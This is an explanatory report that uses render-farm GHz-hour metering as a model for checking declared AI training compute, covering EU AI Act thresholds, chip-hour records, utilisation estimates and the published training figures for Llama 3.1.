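# Render-farm GHz-hour metering as a model for verifying AI training compute

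## Why training compute is declared and who could check it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, rules in the United States and the European Union have required companies to report a model's training compute to a public authority if it exceeds a set threshold. The authority usually has little evidence for the reported figure beyond the company's word. One possible source of further evidence is the metering record, a log that the owner of the computers keeps, mainly for billing. It lists which machines a customer had, for how long, and sometimes how busy they were.

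Render farms have kept records of this kind for years. A render farm is a company that uses its many computers to calculate the frames of animated films and visual effects for customers who lack the machines. Many farms charge by the GHz-hour, which is one processor core rated at 1 GHz working for one hour. Like a farm's customer, an AI developer that rents chips brings a job that the owner of the machines did not write and pays for the time the job takes.

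There appears to be no published proposal to verify AI training on the model of render-farm billing. The comparison is this report's own analysis and draws on literatures that developed separately. It is useful because render farms have long measured other people's computation and charged for it, so the strengths and limits of that measurement can be examined. However, a farm's customer checks the bill because a mistake costs money, while a regulator is outside the contract and wants to answer a question the bill was not designed to settle.

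### What the number counts and why laws use it

A model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them step by step as the model processes data. Each step takes additions and multiplications on numbers with fractional parts. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. A cluster of chips with a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, if every chip ran at peak speed. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so they take longer.

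Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but that is hard to write into a rule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that test scores exist only after training and that a developer can prepare a model to do badly on them. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. Compute also correlates with both ability and cost. Language models trained with more compute have been better at predicting the next piece of text, a regularity known as a scaling law. Because compute is expensive, a threshold falls on the developers with the most resources; the study puts 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. It also argues that an outsider can in principle check how much hardware a developer used without seeing the model's design, which bears directly on metering.

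Training compute has known weaknesses as a proxy for ability. Algorithms improve each year, so models need less compute to reach the same ability, and some systems gain ability by using more compute when they answer a question, which the training total doesn't include. Erben and colleagues, who accept much of this, recommended raising the EU threshold tenfold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one would catch too many older models. These objections concern where to set the threshold, but the separate question of whether a developer's stated number is true arises at any threshold.

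### The duties in force

The EU's AI Act is the main law that uses such a threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with those capabilities is classified as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act calls the developer the "provider", which is easy to confuse with the cloud provider that owns the machines.

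*Article 52*, in the same edition, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The notification must include the information needed to show that the threshold has been or will be met. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative.

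The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how exact the declared figure must be. They do not bind developers, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. Developers should estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so the first declaration is a forecast that cannot yet be checked against usage records. A developer whose forecast falls below the threshold should keep monitoring its actual use. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and describes the method. The developer may calculate the figure from chip usage or from the model's architecture, if it judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

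That margin matters near the threshold. A developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. If an honest estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the run could have been above or below the threshold.

The guidelines also define what belongs in the total, using distinctions that a meter cannot measure. The developer must count the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. It may leave out safety tests and other evaluations, exploratory research, failed data experiments whose results it discards, and the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during fine-tuning. An hour of chip time costs the same for an excluded evaluation as for training, and may leave the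 same line in a billing log. Erben and colleagues note that per-chip readings cannot separate processes that share a chip, so a developer would have to run counted and uncounted work on different machines.

Developers below the threshold also have duties. *Article 53*, in the Commission's edition, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The contents, listed in *Annex XI*, include the computational resources used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video from text, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Companies that modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties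 if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Erben and colleagues suggest using the energy figure to cross-check the compute figure. This could work when the energy figure comes from electricity meters, which are independent of the developer's arithmetic. But Annex XI lets a developer that does not know its energy consumption derive it from the computational resources used, and an energy figure derived that way cannot confirm the compute figure. Article 53 does empower the Commission to set calculation methods that allow "comparable and verifiable documentation" of both.

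These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers and use these powers when talks are not enough. It has begun to use them, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI")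 models.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with their security and risk management practices. The order took effect in October 2023 and was rescinded in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). It also directed American cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and to report that training, and it required companies to disclose any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s.

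### Who can see what

The developer knows nearly everything about the training run, including the code, the data, the size of the model, the number of chips and the history of failed attempts, but its statement is the one being checked.

Cloud providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware, according to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They argue that this is probably enough to recognise certain kinds of job, such as a large training run, and to estimate the compute it consumed. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to establish which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

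The verifier, whether a regulator or an auditor, has the least information. It has the developer's notification and whatever documents it can demand. Its access to the cloud provider is much weaker, because Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives legal authority to obtain cloud providers' data, and about 75% of data centres lie outside Europe. They consider a voluntary route in which the developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof. This would spare the verifier a legal dispute, but it would let the developer choose which providers to ask.

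Sometimes the developer and the cloud provider are the same company or close partners, which weakens the evidence. Heim and colleagues observe that much of the most advanced AI work takes place at or with the companies that run the largest data centres, and they want oversight to cover a company's internal use of its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari explain that a tenant controls its own programs but not the host system or the hardware, while an owner controls all the software on the machine and could falsify its readings unless something in the chip prevents it. When a company bills itself, there is also no customer with a reason to dispute the bill.

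### Three statements that need different evidence

A declaration of training compute can contain any of three statements, and a record that supports one may be useless for another.

- **"This run used X."** To confirm a figure such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the verifier has to establish that the chips did about that much work, no more and no less, and that the work went into this model. Chip time alone is insufficient, because chips can be idle or busy with something else. Erben and colleagues would compare an estimate from hardware use with one from the size of the model and its data. Two honest estimates can differ by a factor of two; a gap of more than ten would count as evidence of non-compliance.

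- **"This run stayed below X."** Here a ceiling is enough. Suppose that all the chips available for the run, working at their theoretical peak for the whole period, could have performed 8 × 10^24 FLOP at most. The run was then under the EU threshold, whatever software the developer used, and nobody has to look inside the job. The difficulty lies in the word "all". A developer can split one run among several cloud providers, each of which sees only its own share.

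- **"There were no other runs."** This covers everything the developer did anywhere, including on machines the verifier has never heard of. A perfect record from one provider has no bearing on what happened at the next. Erben and colleagues look to other sources for this: identity checks on large cloud customers, a map of known clusters, disclosure of bulk chip sales, and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

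### Reasons to misstate the figure

Developers have an obvious incentive to understate their training compute. A developer that reports less than 10^25 FLOP avoids the presumption of systemic risk and the work that comes with it, and one that reports nothing may hope to avoid the Act altogether. Heim and colleagues warn more generally that self-reporting may become unreliable as the incentives to obscure results grow.

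Erben and colleagues discuss verification only for those two cases, but a developer may also gain by overstating its compute. Investors, customers and rivals may well take a very large training run as a sign of strength, and a press release carries none of the duties of a notification. Regulation could also give developers a reason to overstate. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold that moves with the industry, set at a tenth of the largest known run, and they caution that leading developers might disclose information strategically to shift it. If the largest run on record were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A developer that announced a run of 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold to 10^26, and models between the old and new thresholds would no longer be covered.

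A complete record of chip time can reveal some overstatements of training compute, but it can't reveal an understatement by itself. The record sets an upper limit on the computation the chips could have performed, so a declaration above that limit must be false, but any lower figure is consistent with the record. Suppose the chips could have performed 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer declares 9 × 10^24. The developer could say that the chips spent the rest of the time idle, running experiments, or answering users' questions. To contradict this, the verifier would have to find out how the developer used more than three-quarters of the chips' capacity.

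## How a render farm meters a job in GHz-hours

A render farm's bill measures machine time, which can differ from useful work, just as it can in a record of AI chip use, and render jobs are small enough to follow from start to finish. The customer supplies a scene file describing the objects, materials, lights and cameras in a film sequence. A program called a renderer uses the file to calculate the sequence one image, or frame, at a time. A ten-second shot at 24 frames a second needs 240 frames, and each may take a machine several minutes.

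### From upload to invoice

RebusFarm's *Render Farm FAQ* describes a typical job. A plugin in the customer's 3D program checks the scene for unsupported features, and a companion program uploads the scene. The farm puts the job in a queue and distributes the frames among its machines. Each machine opens the scene and calculates its frames, and the companion program downloads the finished images to the customer's computer. While the job runs, the customer can open a control panel that lists each frame's status, priority, cost and render time.

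Customers usually pay in advance. Super Renders Farm sells credits at one dollar each, deducts them while the job runs, and pauses the job if the balance reaches zero, according to its *Pricing and credits explained*. RebusFarm also pauses the job but lets every machine finish its current frame, so a customer can end up with a negative balance and must pay it off before downloading the images.

The invoice and the usage record are often separate documents. Super Renders Farm issues an invoice when a customer buys credits. By default, the invoice lists the date, amount, payment method, account email address and transaction reference. The credits never expire, so the customer may spend them a year later. Anyone who wants to know how much computing a job used has to ask for that job's record. Support staff can supply the GHz-hours frame by frame, and each job also comes with a total, according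 to Super Renders Farm's *Render Farm Pricing Models Compared*.

### Cores, clock speed and time

A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and its clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles a second. Super Renders Farm gives the usual formula:

GHz-hours = number of cores × clock speed in GHz × render time in hours

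In the company's example, a machine with 64 cores at 3.5 GHz takes a quarter of an hour to render one frame. The frame uses 64 × 3.5 × 0.25 = 56 GHz-hours and, at $0.004 per GHz-hour, costs $0.224. If several machines share a job, the farm adds up their GHz-hours, so thirty identical machines working for one hour count the same as one working for thirty hours.

The formula multiplies the machine's rated capacity by the time the job held the machine, although Super Renders Farm describes it as payment for "the actual processor cycles consumed". A core therefore adds the same amount to the bill whether it is working or idle. Suppose the 15-minute frame begins with five minutes of preparation that can run on only one core. The other 63 cores are idle during that time and account for about 18 of the 56 GHz-hours, but the frame still costs $0.224. Processors have built-in counters for the cycles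 and instructions they execute, but the farms' published formulas don't use them.

A meter of this kind measures the hardware allocated to a customer, not the work the hardware did. Academic computing services use the same approach. The *Resource Pricing Model* of NAISS, Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, sets hourly prices for cores, memory and storage based on "allocated resources, not actual resource utilization". Allocation is easy to measure because the owner needs only the machine's specification, a start time and a stop time, and never has to look at what the customer is running.

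### What counts as one GHz

Render farms define the GHz-hour differently. RebusFarm defines it as one hour of rendering by a single-core "P4" at 1 GHz, presumably Intel's Pentium 4 from the early 2000s. A current core does more in each cycle than a Pentium 4 did, so if the definition were taken literally, a current 3 GHz core would count as more than 3 GHz-hours per hour.

GarageFarm's *Only pay for what you render* explains the unit by multiplying a machine's cores by its clock speed, so 22 cores at 2.5 GHz are rated at 55 GHz. Ten such machines use 550 GHz-hours in an hour, which costs $13.20 on the cheapest plan. The company's hourly prices suggest that its real ratings follow a different rule. The formula would rate one of its AMD Epyc machines, with 32 cores at 2.44 GHz, at 78 GHz. But the top price for that machine is $8.64 an hour, and the top rate is $0.072 per GHz-hour, which implies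 a rating of 120 GHz. The same calculation for an Intel Xeon machine with 44 cores at 2.20 GHz gives about 111 GHz, against 96.8 by the formula. The Xeon machine therefore costs less than the Epyc machine even though the formula rates it higher. GarageFarm may be using the higher speeds that processors reach for short periods, or adjusting for test results.

Fox Renderfarm's *Cost Estimator Formula* multiplies a unit price by the number of threads and the render time, without including clock speed. A thread is one stream of instructions, and many processors can run two on each core. Even so, Super Renders Farm lists Fox among the farms that charge by the GHz-hour. Nguyen (2026), an employee of the rental company iRender, gives another version in the guide *Cloud Render Farm Pricing Explained*. In her example, a 3.5 GHz machine used for two hours consumes 7 GHz-hours. She leaves out the number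 of cores; with 64 cores, the usual formula would give 448 GHz-hours.

Super Renders Farm defines the GHz-hour in two ways. Its help page gives the formula based on cores and clock speed, but its *What will your render cost?* says the company sets the number of GHz-hours a machine uses per hour from the machine's score on Cinebench R20, a standard rendering test, rather than from clock speed. An hour on one machine costs $0.99 to $1.27 at the basic rate of $0.004 per GHz-hour, so it must count as roughly 248 to 318 GHz-hours. The formula gives only 224 for the 64-core machine in the help page's example, and 96.8 for the 44-core, 2.2 GHz machine in the company's *Cloud Render Farm Pricing Explained*. A customer who used the formula to check a bill for the 44-core machine could find about three times as many units as expected, and the bill could still be correct under the company's benchmark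 rule.

A Blender forum user complained in *Blender Render Farm Comparisons* that farms use different units, which makes their prices hard to compare, and ran test scenes to work out an "effective frequency" for each farm. A verifier given a total in GHz-hours would likewise need to know which rule the farm used to calculate it.

### Equal GHz-hours, unequal work

Even with a shared definition, a GHz-hour would not always represent the same amount of work, because processors differ in how much they do per cycle. GarageFarm publishes test results for the two machines described above. Dividing each result by the machine's cores × clock speed shows how much work that machine does per GHz-hour.

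| Test | AMD Epyc, 32 cores at 2.44 GHz | Intel Xeon, 44 cores at 2.20 GHz | Work per GHz-hour, Epyc relative to Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinebench 23 (score) | 31,222 | 25,222 | 1.53 |
| Corona (rays per second) | 9.74 million | 9.86 million | 1.22 |
| Thea (score) | 4,730 | 5,846 | 1.00 |

The makers of the Corona and Thea renderers supply tests based on them. One GHz-hour on the Epyc machine does 53% more work than one on the Xeon in Cinebench, but the same amount in Thea. The difference therefore depends on the software as well as the processor, so no single correction factor would suit all three programs.

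Billing by benchmark score avoids the crudest errors of billing by clock speed, since a newer processor that does more per cycle also gets a higher score. But the score is only accurate for jobs that resemble the test. If a farm billed these two machines by their Cinebench 23 scores, an hour on the Epyc would cost 24% more than an hour on the Xeon. That would be fair to a customer whose job behaved like Cinebench, but for Thea, clock speed happens to be the accurate measure. A Thea customer billed by Cinebench score would pay 24% more per hour for a machine that was 19% slower, and would use about 53% more units for the same images.

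Physicists had the same difficulty when they shared computers. GridWiki's *NDPF Node Performance*, a page for administrators of a physics computing site, lists the factors by which the site multiplied processor time to allow for faster machines. For one type of machine, the benchmark gave a factor of 1.68, but the site's tests with a real physics program showed that the machine was twice as fast as the reference. An hour on it therefore did about 19% more work for that program than the accounts recorded.

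For graphics processors (GPUs), clock speed is an even worse guide, and many farms use the OctaneBench-hour, which is the card's score on the OctaneBench test multiplied by the hours of use. Super Renders Farm counts one Nvidia RTX 5090 as 1,731 points, so at $0.003 per OctaneBench-hour, an hour on the card costs about $5.19. The test comes from OTOY, the company behind the Octane renderer, whose *OctaneBench® 2025.2* explains that results can be compared only if everyone runs the same version, scenes and settings. Cinebench's Microsoft Store listing also warns users not to compare R23 scores with those of earlier versions. A bill in benchmark units therefore needs to include the test's name and version.

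Here too, the score reflects performance in some programs better than in others. In GarageFarm's list, Nvidia's L40S card scores 1.99 times as high as its older RTX A5000 on OctaneBench, but 2.59 times as high on the test for Blender, a widely used 3D program. A Blender user therefore gets about 30% more work from one OctaneBench-hour on the L40S than from one on the A5000. The gap could be wider for AI training, which relies mainly on the parts of the card that multiply matrices. A rendering score doesn't measure those parts, so a conversion to FLOP has to start from the chip's arithmetic rate.

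### Price and computation

Prices vary too much for a verifier to estimate compute reliably from the money paid, even though companies keep financial records for years and accountants check them.

Part of the variation comes from urgency. Super Renders Farm charges the basic rate for Standard priority, twice that for Fast and four times for Fastest. Higher priority gets the images to the customer sooner, but *How pricing works in a render farm?* (2022) notes that it does not affect image quality on GarageFarm's plans. Large purchases earn discounts, which range from 5% to 60% in RebusFarm's *Render Farm Prices and Discounts*, and students get 50% off. The largest discount at Super Renders Farm is 30%, so 1,000 GHz-hours there can cost $2.80 for a large customer at Standard priority or $16 for a small customer at Fastest.

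Prices also differ between farms and over time. Super Renders Farm compared its own rate of $0.004 per GHz-hour with RebusFarm's $0.0141 and GarageFarm's $0.024, but cautioned that differences in the farms' hardware offset part of the gap. In September 2009, RebusFarm (2009) advertised 9.9 cents per GHz-hour, apparently in euros. It now charges 1.39 US cents. The same payment would buy several times as many GHz-hours today, and probably more work per GHz-hour.

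Some charges have little to do with the amount of computation. Fox Renderfarm adds 20% for a machine with 128 GB of memory and 40% for one with 256 GB. Software licences can cost more than machine time. In a worked example for Deadline Cloud, Amazon's cloud rendering service, a $176.60 job includes $132 for licences for the Arnold renderer and less than $38 for machine time. GarageFarm also compensates customers for frames that its own system spoiled, which lowers the bill but not the number of hours the machines ran.

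### One set of images, two totals

Super Renders Farm gives the example of an architectural animation with 240 frames, each of which takes 18 minutes on a 44-core machine at 2.2 GHz. The job takes 72 machine-hours at 96.8 GHz per machine, or 6,969.6 GHz-hours. The same images can take a different number of GHz-hours even when the farm, the machine and the definition of a GHz-hour stay the same.

This figure leaves out the time a machine needs to open the scene, which Super Renders Farm puts at 30 to 90 seconds per frame for heavy scenes. The customer can reduce loading time by having each machine render more frames before it closes the scene. If a machine renders five frames per session instead of one, it loads the scene once rather than five times, but fewer machines can work at once and the job finishes later. The totals below assume that loading takes 60 seconds.

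| | One frame per session | Five frames per session |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times a machine loads the scene | 240 | 48 |
| Loading time in machine-hours | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GHz-hours for loading | 387.2 | 77.4 |
| GHz-hours for rendering | 6,969.6 | 6,969.6 |
| Total GHz-hours | 7,356.8 | 7,047.0 |

The difference is about 310 GHz-hours, or 4%, for identical images. RebusFarm charges only for "engine time". If that means the time reported by the renderer, it leaves out loading, which Super Renders Farm notes is excluded from the renderer's timer. Both versions of the job would then come to a third total, 6,969.6 GHz-hours, although one occupied the machines for more than three hours longer.

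Failed frames can make a bigger difference. A frame may fail because a texture file is missing or the machine runs out of memory, but it still uses machine time until it stops. If 24 of the 240 frames failed just before finishing and the farm rendered them again, the job would need another 697 GHz-hours to produce the same 240 images. The farm might charge for the lost time or refund it, depending on who caused the failure, so the bill might not include the extra GHz-hours.

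### Managed farms and machine rental

What a farm can report about these hours depends on who runs the software. A managed farm runs the software itself. It receives the scene file, opens it in a known version of a known renderer, and produces the images. Super Renders Farm keeps frame-by-frame logs and shows previews while the job runs, and RebusFarm records the render time and cost of each frame.

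These materials let the farm check its meter against the work. If a customer disputed the 18 minutes for a frame, the farm could re-render it on the same type of machine and compare the time and the image. A large discrepancy would need an explanation. The check isn't perfect, because some 3D programs allow scene files to contain scripts, which could do other calculations during the render. But the customer would have to hide the script in a file that the farm holds and can inspect. The farm also has to keep the evidence. Super Renders Farm sets no date for deleting finished images, but deletes them if the customer asks.

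A customer who rents a machine controls all of it, usually through a remote desktop, and installs the software, loads the scene and starts the render. According to Super Renders Farm, the rental company charges from the moment the machine starts until the customer shuts it down, and preparation takes 30 to 60 minutes per session. Billed hours are typically 1.3 to 1.8 times rendering hours, while on a managed farm the two are nearly equal. These figures come from a managed farm that competes with rental companies, but Nguyen also says in iRender's own guide that customers pay for the server's time whatever they do with it. She warns that if a render finishes at two in the morning and the customer doesn't shut the machine down until eight, the six idle hours add $49 to the bill. Idle hours and rendering hours look the same in the metering record.

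The record also would not show that a customer had used the machine for something other than rendering. GarageFarm is mainly a managed farm, but it also rents out servers that the customer fully controls. Some contain eight Nvidia Tesla V100 chips, which many AI researchers have used for training. A customer who trained a neural network on one of these servers would get the same kind of bill as a customer who rendered an advertisement. An AI developer that rents chips from a cloud provider would likewise get a bill that doesn't show what it used them for.

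Deadline Cloud offers both arrangements and bills them differently. With what AWS calls a service-managed fleet, Amazon supplies and manages the machines. The worked example above has 400 frames of 30 minutes each, or 200 hours of work. The bill lists 110 hours on one type of machine, 45 hours on each of two others, and 200 hours of Arnold licences. The machine-hours and licence-hours match, which is good evidence that the machines spent their time running Arnold. This evidence exists only when the customer rents the software by the hour, because the bill has no line for Arnold if customers use their own licences.

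With a customer-managed fleet, the customer connects its own machines to Deadline Cloud, which only coordinates the work. AWS charges for the time each machine stays connected, regardless of its size or whether it is busy. If one machine is connected for 10 hours and another for 25, AWS bills for 35 hours. In Amazon's example, a customer renders 600 one-hour frames, 400 on computers in its own building and 200 on machines rented from Amazon. The Deadline Cloud charge covers 600 hours at $0.015 each. A separate charge identifies the type of the rented machines, but neither charge shows how powerful the computers in the customer's building are, so the bill isn't enough to calculate the job's total GHz-hours.

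### Many jobs, one total

In Super Renders Farm's first example, one frame that took 15 minutes used 56 GHz-hours. Fifteen one-minute frames on the same machine would give the same total, as would a frame that failed after 15 minutes, or a machine with 44 cores at 2.2 GHz that ran for about 35 minutes. On a rented machine, the total could come from a physics simulation, a small training run or no work at all. The formula multiplies cores, clock speed and time, none of which describes the software, and many combinations of the three give the same product.

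A more detailed record would rule out some of these possibilities. A list of machines with start and stop times would show whether the job ran on the 64-core machine or the 44-core one, and a frame log would show whether it rendered one long frame or fifteen short ones. But to tell rendering from other kinds of calculation, a verifier would need evidence about the job itself, such as the scene file, software log or images. A managed farm has this evidence, but a rental company normally doesn't. All of this assumes that the meter's readings are accurate, which a verifier may have separate reasons to doubt.

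A false account of a job can therefore match an accurate record. Suppose a customer rents thirty 44-core machines for 2.4 hours each and uses them for a job it wants to hide. It could hand over the real record of 72 machine-hours and claim to have rendered the 240-frame animation. The number of machines, the hours and the GHz-hours would all be correct.

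## From chip-hours to operations: the published record of Llama 3.1 405B

One GHz-hour is 3.6 × 10^12 processor cycles. Simple code may perform one operation per cycle. Wide vector instructions, which apply the same calculation to many numbers at once, can raise this to about 64. AMD's EPYC 9965, for example, has 192 cores with a base speed of 2.25 GHz, so a render farm's formula would rate it at 432 GHz. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the processor's peak as about 27 trillion FLOP/s, or a little over 60 operations per cycle.

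One GHz-hour can therefore represent between 3.6 × 10^12 and 2.3 × 10^14 operations. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would take between 43 billion and 2.8 trillion GHz-hours.

Developers train large models on specialised AI chips rather than ordinary processors, so the counterpart of the GHz-hour is the chip-hour, one AI chip allocated for one hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes it as the industry's standard billing metric. Like the GHz-hour, it measures allocation rather than work, but manufacturers publish a peak arithmetic rate for each type of chip. Nvidia gives 989 trillion FLOP/s for its H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so an H100-hour represents at most 3.56 × 10^18 operations. The older A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s, less than a third of the H100's rate, so a record of chip-hours is of little use unless it names the chip.

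### Two formulas

The hardware-based formula starts from the machines:

Training compute = number of chips × peak rate × training time × utilisation

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and the cloud provider can supply this figure. The manufacturer can supply the peak rate, which depends on the number format, so the verifier needs to know which format the developer used. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the job achieved, and normally only the developer knows it. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations can't start until others finish.

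The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces in full, include this formula. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, the developer takes a weighted average of their peak rates.

The parameter-based formula starts from the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

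A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, so the total is about six operations per active parameter per token.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) calculates its training compute as 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines define the parameter count as the total but offer the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every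 token.

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based formula for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* that calculating from the model's architecture is more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues would have developers calculate both figures and report their harmonic mean, a type of average that leans towards the lower figure.

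### The figures for Llama 3.1 405B

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model with 405 billion parameters. The model is old now, but Meta published an unusually full account of its training. Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes in the family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s. At that number, 30.84 million H100-hours would take 78 days. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, gives the number of training tokens as 15.6 trillion.

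The parameter-based formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as the compute budget in Meta's paper. The formula leaves out most of the operations in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. The number of these operations per token grows with the length of the text. Most of the training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used sequences of 131,000. Erben and colleagues allowed for this and got 4.06 × 10^25. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one 8,192-token sequence, which works out to 4.1 × 10^25 for the whole run.

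The hardware-based estimate starts from 30.84 million H100 hours, which would be 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at the chip's 16-bit peak. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the sequence length.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens, simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Parameters and tokens, with attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
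| Chip-hours at Meta's utilisation, 38–43% | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at typical utilisation, 20–60% | 2.2–6.6 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 100% of peak | 1.10 × 10^26 |

The estimates from Meta's own utilisation figures are 3% to 16% higher than the estimate that includes attention. The model card describes the hours as the total GPU time required for training, which may include fine-tuning and time when the chips were waiting. Chip failures probably explain little of the difference. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures, which occurred about every three hours, reduced the run's utilisation by about 1%.

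A verifier who had the chip-hours but not Meta's utilisation would have to use a general range. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%, which produces the threefold spread in the table. The spread doesn't affect whether this model exceeds the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since utilisation would have to be below about 9% for the run to fall under it.

### How much utilisation varies

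The smaller models in the same family show how misleading a general range can be. The table uses the model card's round figure of 15 trillion tokens for the 8B and 70B models. The last column shows the utilisation at which the chip-hours would match the parameter-based estimate.

| Model | H100-hours | Parameter-based estimate (FLOP) | Chip-hours at 100% of peak (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
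| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.10 × 10^26 | 35% |

A verifier who assumed 40% utilization for all three models would overstate the 8B model's compute almost threefold. The 70B model would come out at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, right at the EU threshold, although the parameter-based estimate is 6.3 × 10^24. The model card doesn't explain why the smaller models used so many hours for their size. Their chips may have run less efficiently, or the hours may include other work.

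Other developers report a similar range. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the main training phase of the Italian model of that name used about 235,000 A100-hours and achieved 21% of the chips' peak. That comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Utilisation in two later phases was 14% and 8%, so a figure from one phase may not apply to all of a model's recorded chip-hours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% utilisation on H100s.

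An annex to the Commission's guidelines contains a more extreme case. It estimates the compute of a language model with 1 billion parameters at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed 50% utilisation. Under the parameter-based formula, that much compute would mean training on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest number in the annex's other examples. The Commission doesn't name the model, but the description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which *UberWeb* lists with 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's estimate.

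A twelvefold gap exceeds the factor of ten that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance. If the model is Llama 3.2 1B, an assumed utilisation was enough to produce the gap without anyone making a false statement. A verifier should therefore ask how the developer used the chip-hours before treating the gap as suspicious.

The Commission sets the 30% margin and also expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A developer that measured its utilisation can meet the margin, but a verifier with only the chip-hours can't. With 30% either way, the highest allowed value is about 1.9 times the lowest, whereas the top of the usual utilisation range is three times the bottom.

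### When the two estimates are not independent

The most common measure of utilisation, model FLOP utilisation, depends on the size of the model. In Nvidia's version, it is the number of operations one training step should require, divided by the number the chips could have performed during the step at their peak rate. Putting this utilisation into the hardware-based formula cancels out the peak rate and the chip time, leaving the operations per step multiplied by the number of steps, which is the parameter-based estimate.

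*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes enough detail to check both formulas. Its largest model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, so the parameter-based estimate is 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The run used 6,300 chip-hours on Nvidia GH200s, with each chip sustaining 415 trillion FLOP/s, which gives 9.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The results differ by less than 5%, which is good evidence that the hours, step times and token count are consistent. But if the researchers calculated the 415 trillion figure from the model's size, as is usual, the agreement is not evidence for the size itself.

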